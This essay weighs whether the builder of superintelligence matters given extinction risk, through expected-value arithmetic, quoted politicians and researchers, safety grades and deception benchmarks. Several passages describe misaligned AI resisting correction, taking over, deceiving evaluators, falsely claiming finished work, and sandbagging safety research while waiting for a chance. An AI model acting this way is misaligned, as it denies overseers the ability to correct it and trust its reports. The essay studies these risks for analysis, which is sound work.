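# Does it matter whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, if superintelligence could kill everyone?

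## What would it mean to be indifferent about who builds superintelligence first?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and scientific research. Developers in the United States and China are building increasingly capable AI, and some leaders of the American companies say openly that the technology could put humanity at risk. If they are right, does it still matter which country builds ASI first?

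The danger they have in mind is mostly misalignment. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing out its goals, so it may end up pursuing goals they did not want. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. In a weak system, people can notice the fault and train it out. A superintelligent system could anticipate this and prevent it, because it would plan better than the people trying to correct it. If misaligned AI gains lasting control over human affairs, the result is called an AI takeover.

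A takeover might not kill anyone, and people might live on with food, shelter and even comfort, but with no more say over their future than animals in a reserve have. So it helps to separate two quantities. Extinction risk, or p, is the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, has a p of 25 percent from takeovers and sees another 25 percent chance that people survive without power. Value given survival, or V, is how good the future would be on average if people survive, on a scale where extinction is 0. The average includes futures in which people have no power, and a future of endless misery would score below zero.

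On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A federal agency that writes about "SI" may therefore mean any AI, including a spam filter. Here, "superintelligence" keeps its older, narrower sense.

### The view that being first decides everything

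Trump summed up the official American position on 13 September 2026, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. When a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, an Associated Press story, that he also thought winning would itself help to address the risks. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces". The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

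Two weeks later, at the end of a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump was blunter. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). He ruled out working with China on the technology because, he said, a country in the lead does not open its work to the other side. He called the fear that everybody would die a hoax, and said the same of global warming.

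At a Breitbart News event in Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". The technology columnist Elgan (2026) quotes the first remark in order to attack it in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. Bessent argued on military grounds that a Chinese lead would make America's strategic strengths irrelevant and that even its enormous defence budget would no longer protect it, according to a report from the Spanish news agency EFE in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that in June he had ranked a Chinese lead above every other AI risk to the country.

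Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is often quoted alongside these two. Elgan places his remark that American prosperity and safety depend on winning the AI race next to the September quotations, but Coons made it ten months earlier, on 6 November 2025, when he and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced a Senate resolution on American "dominance" in AI. In a press release from his office, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons argues that if China leapt ahead, it could strengthen its weapons, step up cyberattacks on American industry and threaten the US economy. The release also puts the American advantage in computing power at between 43 and 120 times China's, and the resolution backs export controls on advanced chips to preserve it.

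Coons sounded different on CNN on 14 September 2026, when a host asked him whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis over AI. He replied that it was hard to call it sleepwalking "when we're actively running into a crisis". Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to respond before a disaster and said the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI seemed "scared by their own inventions". His two statements don't contradict each other, because a person can want the United States in front and also think that it is heading somewhere terrible.

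Most of these arguments are about V, not p. If talk of extinction is a hoax, p is close to zero and the only remaining worry is what the winner does with superintelligence. The exception is Trump's remark that winning would help with the risks, which is a claim about p that he did not explain. V also depends on whose good is counted. Bessent was talking about the security of Americans, but a Kenyan or a Brazilian might value the same two futures quite differently. From here on, V counts everybody, so an American who gives extra weight to Americans will see a larger gap between the two futures than V shows.

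The policy has continued after the September quarrel. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, ABC News reported. Five days earlier, company executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on stronger internal controls and reviews of their models, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). So the government does want some safeguards, provided it can keep its lead.

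### The view that nobody wins

The Bangor Daily News opinion piece *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (10 September 2026) states the opposite view in its headline. The usual argument for this view is that winning the race is worth something only if the winner can use the superintelligence, and a misaligned one would not serve the country that built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold a particularly firm version of this view.

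But the slogan applies only if control fails. If the builder keeps control, somebody has won, and it may matter a good deal who. To conclude that nobody wins, one has to assume that control will fail whoever builds superintelligence.

Other critics of the race do not go that far. Elgan thinks misalignment threatens both countries and that they should cooperate to prevent it, and he regards treaties as the least bad approach, as with nuclear weapons. Similarly, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier (the most capable) models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A third group accepts the race but wants a different goal. Senator Mark Kelly writes in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that the goal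 has to be economic opportunity for all Americans. None of these positions includes the claim that the two outcomes are equal.

### How the builder could matter

"US-first" means that a developer based in the United States builds superintelligence first, and "China-first" means that a developer based in China does. Who builds it first could change the extinction risk, the value of the future if people survive, or the time available for safety work.

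The first two combine into an expected value, which is the chance of survival times the value given survival, or (1 − p) × V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that US-first has a p of 20 percent and a V of 100, and China-first has a p of 22 percent and a V of 90. Then US-first is worth 0.80 × 100 = 80 and China-first is worth 0.78 × 90 = 70.2, a difference of 9.8. The 10-point gap in V accounts for 7.9 of that difference (10 times the average chance of survival, 0.79), and the two-percentage-point gap in risk accounts for the other 1.9.

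The two parts can also favour different countries. If the Vs stayed the same but Chinese developers were much more careful, so that their p was just over 11 percent, the two outcomes would be equal at 80. Someone could therefore believe in a sizeable value gap in America's favour and still be indifferent about who is first, or prefer China-first if the Chinese p were slightly lower.

Time for safety work has no term of its own in that product because it acts mainly through p. Testing a system, finding out why it misbehaves and fixing the cause all take months. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could in principle pause for nearly that long to do this work and still be first, while a developer one week ahead could pause for only days. The leader may or may not use its lead this way. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months, Curtis reported in the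 Bloomberg story *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. During talks in Beijing in May, he said the lead was the reason China was interested in discussing guardrails at all, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, a US lead could lower p through negotiation, independently of American engineering.

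Elgan replies that the United States would find it hard to lengthen its lead by going faster, because American advances leak. Chinese developers pick them up through openly released models, hiring, academic collaboration, theft, and "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. He argues that a sprint by US companies therefore speeds up their Chinese rivals too. Both would reach superintelligence sooner, with about the same gap between them and less time for anyone to work on safety.

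Comparing p across the two outcomes can mislead, because p may differ for reasons other than who builds superintelligence first. The United States is ahead now, so if China gets there first, it will probably be because the race became very close or the Americans stopped. A close race leaves little time for caution and might well be deadlier. That would make p higher in worlds where China is first, even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. Helping a US company win such a race by a few days would not remove the danger.

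### Three claims that sound alike

When people say it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, they may mean that the two outcomes are equally good. Indifference in this strict sense is a strong claim, because it requires either that p and V are the same in both cases or that the differences cancel exactly. Someone who has compared the two futures and cannot rank them is not indifferent in this sense, because they have not judged the futures to be equally good.

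More often, people who say they are indifferent mean that the difference is too small to matter beside the risk itself. This may well be right as advice on where to put one's effort. A researcher with ten years to give, who thinks the risk of extinction is 50 percent and the builder's nationality changes the value of the future by one or two percent, should probably spend those years on reducing the risk. But a difference that is small beside extinction can still be very large. One percent of the value of the whole human future is a vast amount, and whether to pursue it depends on what we would have to give up.

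And sometimes they mean that nobody should act to make either country first. This is a claim about conduct, and someone can hold it even if they think the value gap is large. They might expect a far worse life under a Chinese superintelligence and still oppose racing (speeding up development or accepting more danger in order to be first), because racing raises p for everybody.

Arguments on this subject tend to skip steps. "We would be dead either way" supports the claim that it matters little who builds superintelligence first, at least for those who think death very likely. People then take it to mean that it doesn't matter at all, and use it as a reason not to race, which needs a separate argument about how racing changes the risk. Arguments for racing skip steps too. Trump goes from the premise that the winner wins to the conclusion that there should be no brakes, but that conclusion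 also requires assuming that brakes would do more harm than good. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado accepts the rivalry but rejects the conclusion. He wants to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

Two friends driving to dinner on an icy road can face a similar choice. They both slightly prefer the Thai restaurant to the pizzeria and would go there if both kitchens were open late, so they are not indifferent. Then they learn that the Thai kitchen closes in ten minutes, and that they can only make it by driving too fast for the ice. They have pizza, though they still prefer Thai food. If the better meal is worth one unit to them and staying alive is worth a million, one extra chance in 100,000 of a fatal crash outweighs the better meal ten to one,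 so they won't speed even a little.

Someone who only slightly prefers that one country build superintelligence first still has reason to favour it in ways that take very little effort or money and add no danger, and some such ways may exist. Elgan thinks the race with China is the wrong race but still wants more effort to go into stopping American AI from leaking abroad.

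## Does a high risk of extinction make the choice of builder irrelevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody can control superintelligence with current methods, so it makes no difference which country builds it. If they are right, neither the United States nor China can gain the advantage that Bessent and Coons are worried about.

### If nobody can control it

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman interviews Soares about why superintelligence could kill everyone. Soares says AI engineers understand the training process but not the model it produces. He compares them to animal breeders who know how to run the pens but know little about DNA. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable enough AI with unintended goals would compete with people for those resources. It could do so without hating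 anyone, just as builders who put up a skyscraper don't hate the ants on the site.

Companies could still solve this problem if they could learn from failed attempts, but Soares thinks they can do that only with weak systems. If a method of control fails on a model that can copy itself across the internet and seize the world's resources, nobody gets a second attempt. He compares predicting how to fight such a system to someone in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army.

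This argument applies equally to engineers in the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, one of the online answers that accompany their book, in response to the idea that the "good guys" should build superintelligence first. They write that the operators at Chernobyl had a reactor that was well understood in theory and careful safety manuals, which they neglected. AI engineers have no such manual, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good intentions and promises of caution won't help them, because an AI doesn't take on people's preferences just because they are the ones building it.

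That answer doesn't name China, but another, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, lists China among the powers that could jointly enforce a treaty. The answer calls AI development "a race to suicide" and argues that any government that understood the danger would want to stop. It also concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try to build superintelligence if it believed that doing so had a 95 percent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The case against racing therefore depends on the odds being far worse than that.

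Neither author expresses a preference between the two countries in these answers. When Bateman asked about China, Soares said that Chinese officials had signalled some openness to working together, though he acknowledged that such statements are easy to make. He added that everyone shares an interest in not "racing to be the first to lose control".

Soares came closer to the question in his October 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, about what should happen if alignment succeeds. He wrote that alignment researchers often say that if they do the work correctly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job". He argued that whoever controls the first superintelligence should use it to remove the immediate danger, then hand long-term decisions to a process that lets moral views keep developing. They should not permanently lock in the values of any company, government or nation.

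This is a claim about V, and it applies only to a builder who behaves well. Soares was optimistic partly because the researchers he knew took egalitarianism and non-nationalism for granted, but a government that took over their work might have different aims. The essay therefore gives no reason to think that an American and a Chinese government would use superintelligence equally well. The claim that nationality changes nothing has to depend instead on the builder losing control of superintelligence.

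### What a 5 percent chance of survival is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares give AI researchers "almost no chance of success" at alignment. One reply to such pessimism is that the choice of builder still matters if alignment succeeds. This argument came up in online debate over the 2024 essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Suppose extinction is 95 percent likely. Who built superintelligence makes no difference if everyone dies, but in the remaining 5 percent of cases, the country that built it may end up dominating the world, and then it matters a great deal which country that is.

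Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. If superintelligence kills everyone, US-first and China-first are both worth 0. If people survive, US-first is better in the view of anyone who expects more from an American future than from a Chinese one. Such a person can prefer US-first without knowing the probability of extinction, as long as it is below 100 percent.

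The dominance argument works only if p is the same for both countries, so it fails if the choice of builder affects the chance of survival. A driver who dislikes seat belts could use the same reasoning to conclude that he shouldn't wear one, since he will have been more comfortable without it whether he dies on the road today or survives. He should still wear the belt, because it makes him more likely to survive.

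The argument also compares only two outcomes. In the same debate, a critic pointed out that a government that fears a rival's doomsday weapon has options besides building its own or doing nothing. The argument shows which builder to prefer if somebody is going to build superintelligence, but it doesn't settle whether anybody should build it.

With equal risks, the size of the preference is easy to work out. Each outcome is worth (1 − p) × V, so the advantage of US-first is

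(1 − p) × V_US − (1 − p) × V_China = (1 − p) × (V_US − V_China).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 1 for US-first and 0.6 for China-first, so a Chinese-built future that people survive is 60 percent as good as an American-built one. If p, the risk of extinction, is 10 percent, US-first is better by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The advantage falls to 0.2 at 50 percent and 0.02 at 95 percent, and reaches zero only when extinction is certain.

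*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to the book, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that an AI takeover is more than 98 percent likely. The critic accepts that takeover is plausible but thinks the argument doesn't justify so high a figure. If the probability were exactly 98 percent and takeover meant extinction, US-first would be better by 0.008.

Even on Yudkowsky's numbers, therefore, high risk alone doesn't justify strict indifference to which country builds superintelligence first, but it does justify caring much more about reducing the risk. Lowering the American risk by one percentage point, from 98 to 97, would add 0.01 to the value of the US building it first, which is more than the whole difference in value between the US and China building it first.

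### When one builder is safer than the other

Now let the risks differ. With the same values of 1 and 0.6, the two outcomes are equally good when

(1 − p_US) × 1 = (1 − p_China) × 0.6.

Suppose US-first carries a 50 percent risk of extinction and is therefore worth 0.5. China-first matches it only if people's chance of surviving is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 percent, which means a risk of about 17 percent. Chinese developers would have to be careful enough to cut the risk by two thirds. If US-first carries a 90 percent risk, it is worth only 0.1, and China-first matches it at a risk of about 83 percent. A difference in risk of less than seven percentage points would then offset the same gap in value between 1 and 0.6.

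| Risk under US-first | US advantage if China-first is equally risky | Risk at which China-first is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | None (China-first is worse even at zero risk) |
| 50% | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 0.04 | 83.3% |
| 95% | 0.02 | 91.7% |
| 98% | 0.008 | 96.7% |

China-first has to offer about 1.67 times the chance of survival that US-first does, to make up for a future that is only 60 percent as good. When survival is unlikely, a modest cut in risk can be enough. For example, lowering the risk of extinction from 90 to 80 percent doubles the chance that people live. But if the American risk is below 40 percent, no amount of Chinese caution can make up for the gap, because even a perfectly safe China-first is worth only 60 percent as much as a perfectly safe US-first, and US-first is already worth more than that.

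The same arithmetic can work in America's favour. If the risk of extinction were 83.3 percent with the US first and 90 percent with China first, US-first would be ahead by about 0.107, compared with 0.04 if the risk were 90 percent either way. Anyone who thinks extinction is very likely therefore has more reason to ask which country's developers are safer than which country has the better government. Comparing the developers' safety requires evidence beyond this arithmetic.

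At the bottom of the table, where the American risk of extinction is 98 percent, a Chinese risk only 1.3 points lower would reverse the preference, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could be sure that an American future would be far better than a Chinese one if humanity survived, and still have little idea which country he should want to build superintelligence first.

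### Winning matters most when control is least likely

So far this section has treated p and the value gap as independent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to think they rise together. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay published before GPT-5 existed, he says that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and got rich, but this didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity. He finds much the same with cars and computers. Even most military technology works this way. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't.

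Alexander thinks AI would resemble nuclear weapons only in a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, an AI improves its own design so quickly that this period lasts days or even a single night, and a country six months behind could wake up to find that its rival has fusion power and starships. In a slow takeoff, which might last years, a country six months behind would have somewhat worse AI for six months, and it could copy or steal what it lacked.

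But a fast takeoff is also the kind in which people are least likely to keep control. If each generation of AI arrives months after the last, developers can find and fix one generation's problems before they build the next, but they have no chance to do so if the system rewrites itself many times in a night. Alexander adds that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer". This is weak evidence because it mostly reflects whom he knows, but the argument about debugging doesn't depend on it.

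Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, sees the same connection. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, developers would quite likely become unable to control their systems.

Suppose a fast takeoff and a slow one are equally likely. In a fast takeoff, the extinction risk p is 90 percent and the value gap is 0.6, because the winner takes everything. In a slow takeoff, p is 20 percent and the gap is 0.05, because the loser soon catches up. The advantage of the United States building superintelligence first is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in the fast case and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in the slow case, an average of 0.05.

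Multiplying the average chance of survival (45 percent) by the average gap (0.325) gives 0.146, which is almost three times too high. The result is too high because it combines the large gap in the fast world with a chance of survival that comes mostly from the slow world.

The formula (1 − p) × V still works if V is the average gap across the futures that people survive. Only about one in nine of those futures comes from a fast takeoff, so the average gap is about 0.11, and multiplying it by the overall chance of survival, 0.45, gives 0.05 again. Someone who puts the gap at 0.6 because they picture superintelligence as godlike power, and multiplies by the same chance of survival, will get 0.27, more than five times too much.

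One could object that a gap of 0.05 in the slow world is too low. Even without a sudden leap, a lead of a few months might give a country lasting advantages in trade, weapons or the writing of international rules. If the gap in the slow world were 0.3, the average advantage would rise to 0.15. Adding 0.1 to the gap in the slow world raises the average by 0.04, while adding 0.1 in the fast world raises it by only 0.005, because everyone dies in nine out of ten fast worlds whoever builds superintelligence. In this example, then, the prospect of total dominance is a weaker argument for preferring the US than the lasting advantages of a modest lead.

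Alexander still thinks it matters who builds superintelligence. In a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he writes that the more important people expect AI to be, the more important it is that the free world gets it first. But he thinks safety measures affect the race too little for this to be a reason to oppose them. In the earlier essay, he doubted that the choice between having Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg in charge mattered enough to trade against humanity's chance of survival.

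### How high do experts think the risk is?

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by claiming that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would run things as humans do today, and that Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might abruptly slow or stop development, but he thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

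That same month he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looks more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and that it would be significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. He wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He wants this partial halt even though his estimate is far below the 98 percent that critics attribute to Yudkowsky.

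These numbers are chances that something happens by a certain date, whereas p is the chance of extinction once somebody builds superintelligence. Christiano's one-year figures allow a rough conversion. Suppose that only a superintelligent system could take over. If there is a one-in-three chance of such a system within the year, and a 10 percent chance of takeover in that year, then takeover follows in about 30 percent of the cases in which superintelligence arrives. He puts the risk of takeover at full speed well above 10 percent, which would make the share higher.

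Christiano was also talking about takeover, which people might survive. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, but said that even if nobody died, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty".

The share of takeovers that kill everyone makes little difference to the comparison between builders. In the earlier case, the chance of takeover is 50 percent and half of takeovers kill everyone, so p is 25 percent. A third of the futures that people survive are then under AI control. If the AI isn't pursuing its builder's goals, we can value those futures at 0.1 whoever built it. Futures under human control are worth 1 if the US is first and 0.6 if China is, as before. V is therefore 0.7 for US-first and about 0.433 for China-first. Multiplying the gap of 0.267 by the 75 percent chance of survival gives US-first an advantage of 0.2.

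The result is the same as when p was 50 percent and every takeover was fatal. If life under a misaligned AI is equally good or bad whichever country built it, the advantage depends on the chance that people keep control. A takeover eliminates that advantage whether it kills everyone or leaves them alive, so Christiano's coin flip can replace p in the formula.

Estimates from the wider field vary a lot. Bateman said that company heads and Nobel-winning scientists have given figures between 10 and 50 percent for outcomes ranging from a grievous assault on humanity to its total extinction. Soares thought such numbers were too low. He said that in surveys about 49 percent of the field put the chance that AI "just kills us all" above 10 percent, but he was speaking from memory and didn't name a survey.

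His figure resembles the results of a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The questions asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they also covered outcomes in which people live on without power. The survey is now three years old, and Christiano told his Toronto audience that developments in the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely.

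With the values of 1 and 0.6, and the same risk for both countries, the survey's median risk of 5 percent gives US-first an advantage of 0.38. Christiano's 50 percent gives 0.2, and Yudkowsky's 98 percent gives 0.008, about a fiftieth of the advantage at the median. But neither Christiano nor the survey gave separate risks for an American and a Chinese builder. That omission matters little at 5 percent, because US-first would keep its advantage even if a Chinese builder posed no risk at all. If the American risk were 50 percent, a Chinese builder would need about a third of that risk to cancel the advantage. If it were 98 percent, a reduction too small for anyone to measure would be enough.

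## Are American developers safer than Chinese ones?

Many people who want the United States to build superintelligence first think a Chinese developer would take risks with alignment that American companies avoid. They argue that people can keep control of a superintelligence with something like today's methods, that doing so takes extra time and money, and that American developers are more likely to spend it.

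Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first step because they think no developer has a method that would work, however much effort it put in. People who expect alignment to be easy reject the second. In their view, a company that trains its AI to be a useful product gets an obedient system with almost no extra effort, and Chinese companies want useful products as much as American ones do. Critics of the American companies tend to accept the first two steps and reject the last. They doubt that companies competing for customers will slow down, and some expect the Chinese Communist Party to be more cautious because it would not tolerate a rival for power.

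Whether American developers are more willing to make sacrifices for safety matters only if the sacrifice required is moderate. If safety required no sacrifice, developers in both countries would choose it, and if it required stopping work for ten years, probably neither would. One researcher has guessed that spending 5 percent more than is commercially convenient might reduce the risk of AI takeover to about 50 percent. A Chinese company might well spend that much too. Reducing the risk from 50 percent to 5 would presumably require a far larger sacrifice, and developers could differ in their willingness to make it.

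### What the companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

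| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score (F = 0, A = 4) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
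| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Much of the gap comes from testing and from safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies have published a framework, but none of the Chinese companies has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, so that a refusal can't hide a dangerous ability. They use outside testers and pay people who report flaws. The reviewers found little or nothing of this kind to assess at the Chinese companies.

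An F for risk assessment could mean that a company does no testing or that it doesn't publish its tests. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Ten of the 37 indicators measure disclosure, including whether a company reports to a G7 process and has signed an EU code of practice, which aren't obvious steps for a Chinese company. The reviewers praised Z.ai for building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba for disclosing more than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. But they thought the Chinese companies mostly did what their government required, and said that as a strategy for highly advanced AI this was "complete passivity".

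The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to p, and the American lead in them is small. No company got more than a D+. The reviewers wrote that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Chinese developers share part of that advantage because they can read whatever research the Americans publish, though they would still need staff and computing power to apply it.

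American companies have become less willing to promise the most demanding safety measure, which is to stop development. Anthropic used to commit to pausing unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It now says it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. Russell went further in a comment that the institute published with the grades, saying that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Chinese companies have no frameworks that could contain such pledges, so this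 comparison doesn't favor them. But the American companies' retreat weakens the claim that they will make large sacrifices for safety.

It also matters which American company builds superintelligence first, especially to someone who trusts American developers because of Anthropic's record. Anthropic scored two grade points above xAI, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and xAI scored below the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

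Outside scrutiny has grown since the institute stopped collecting evidence. In June, almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI indicated that its staff were using a model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

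Nobody knows how to convert a grade into a probability of extinction. But suppose better practice lowers the American risk from 50 to 45 percent while the Chinese risk stays at 50. With the earlier values of 1 for US-first and 0.6 for China-first, the advantage of US-first rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If both risks start at 90 percent and better practice lowers the American risk to 85, the advantage rises from 0.04 to 0.09. But people who put the risk that high are less likely to believe these practices work.

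### Do Chinese models deceive more?

A company's practices are only indirect evidence about its models. Several groups have tested how often the models deceive. This matters for control because a model that deceives its developers can pass safety tests it should fail.

Some figures cited in online debates favour China. They give a deception rate of 14.5 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5, against 46.77 and 58.65 percent for the larger and smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. But GPT-OSS dates from August 2025, and OpenAI keeps its best models closed, while Chinese companies release many of theirs. A test restricted to open models therefore compares a leading Chinese system with two of OpenAI's weaker ones, and leaves out the American models closest to superintelligence.

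Another test, however, found more deception in some Chinese models than in an American one. On some questions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitor flagged 8 to 15 percent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS as deceptive, compared with 52 to 64 percent from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The shares for two other Chinese models, GLM and Alibaba's Qwen, were similar to DeepSeek-R1's. On other questions in the paper, GPT-OSS deceived at least 69 percent of the time. A newer Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, behaved much like GPT-OSS.

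Tests that include closed American models give a fairer comparison. *Four Bridges* (2026) had each model play a game with other AI agents 49 times and counted how often the model with inside information chose to deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. It put them under pressure and looked for deception, such as claiming to have finished work that was incomplete. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) uses software engineering tasks with no added reward or pressure and scores active and passive deception separately.

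| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| *Four Bridges* | GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, GPT-5.6 Luna 49%, GPT-5.6 Terra 6% | GLM-5.2 78% |
| *AgentDecept* | GPT-5.6 Sol 15% | GLM 5.3 FlashX 14% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, active | Gemini 3.5 Flash 91%, Claude Opus 4.8 3%, GPT-5.5 2.5% | Not the highest or lowest |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive | GPT-5.5 44%, Claude Opus 4.8 0% | Kimi K2.6 99% |

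Three versions of one OpenAI model range from 6 to 90 percent in the same game. GLM-5.2 falls within that range at 78 percent, and with only 49 games each, the difference between its score and Sol's 90 percent is not statistically significant. On the software tasks, Google had the worst score for active deception, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, had the worst for passive deception. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest rate in *AgentDecept*.

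The ranking also depends on the test. Sol deceived far more often than Terra in the game, but much less than Terra in the long tasks of *DecepEval* (2026) that gave models an inducement to deceive. In the same benchmark, xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived much less than two Claude models when there was no inducement, but more than both when there was one. Since researchers can't get a stable ranking for two models from the same company, they can't yet get one for two countries.

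Some false statements are mistakes rather than deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accounts for this in testing ten American and eight Chinese models. Each model first answers a neutral question. If the answer shows that it knows the relevant fact, the researchers then check whether it misleads a customer about that fact. Most of the evidence may still concern the wrong sort of deception. All 50 benchmarks that *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reviewed test for fabrication, but a misaligned AI waiting for its chance might say nothing false for months. It could keep quiet about what it had noticed, or do badly on purpose when asked to help with safety research.

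### Does censorship teach models to lie?

A popular theory holds that censorship will make Chinese models more deceptive in the long run. *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (Reddy, 2026) points out that China strictly censors generative AI services within its borders. Developers therefore train their models to give acceptable answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. According to the theory, this rewards a model for giving answers that differ from the information it has learned, and a model that has learned to do this for the Communist Party could later do it for goals of its own.

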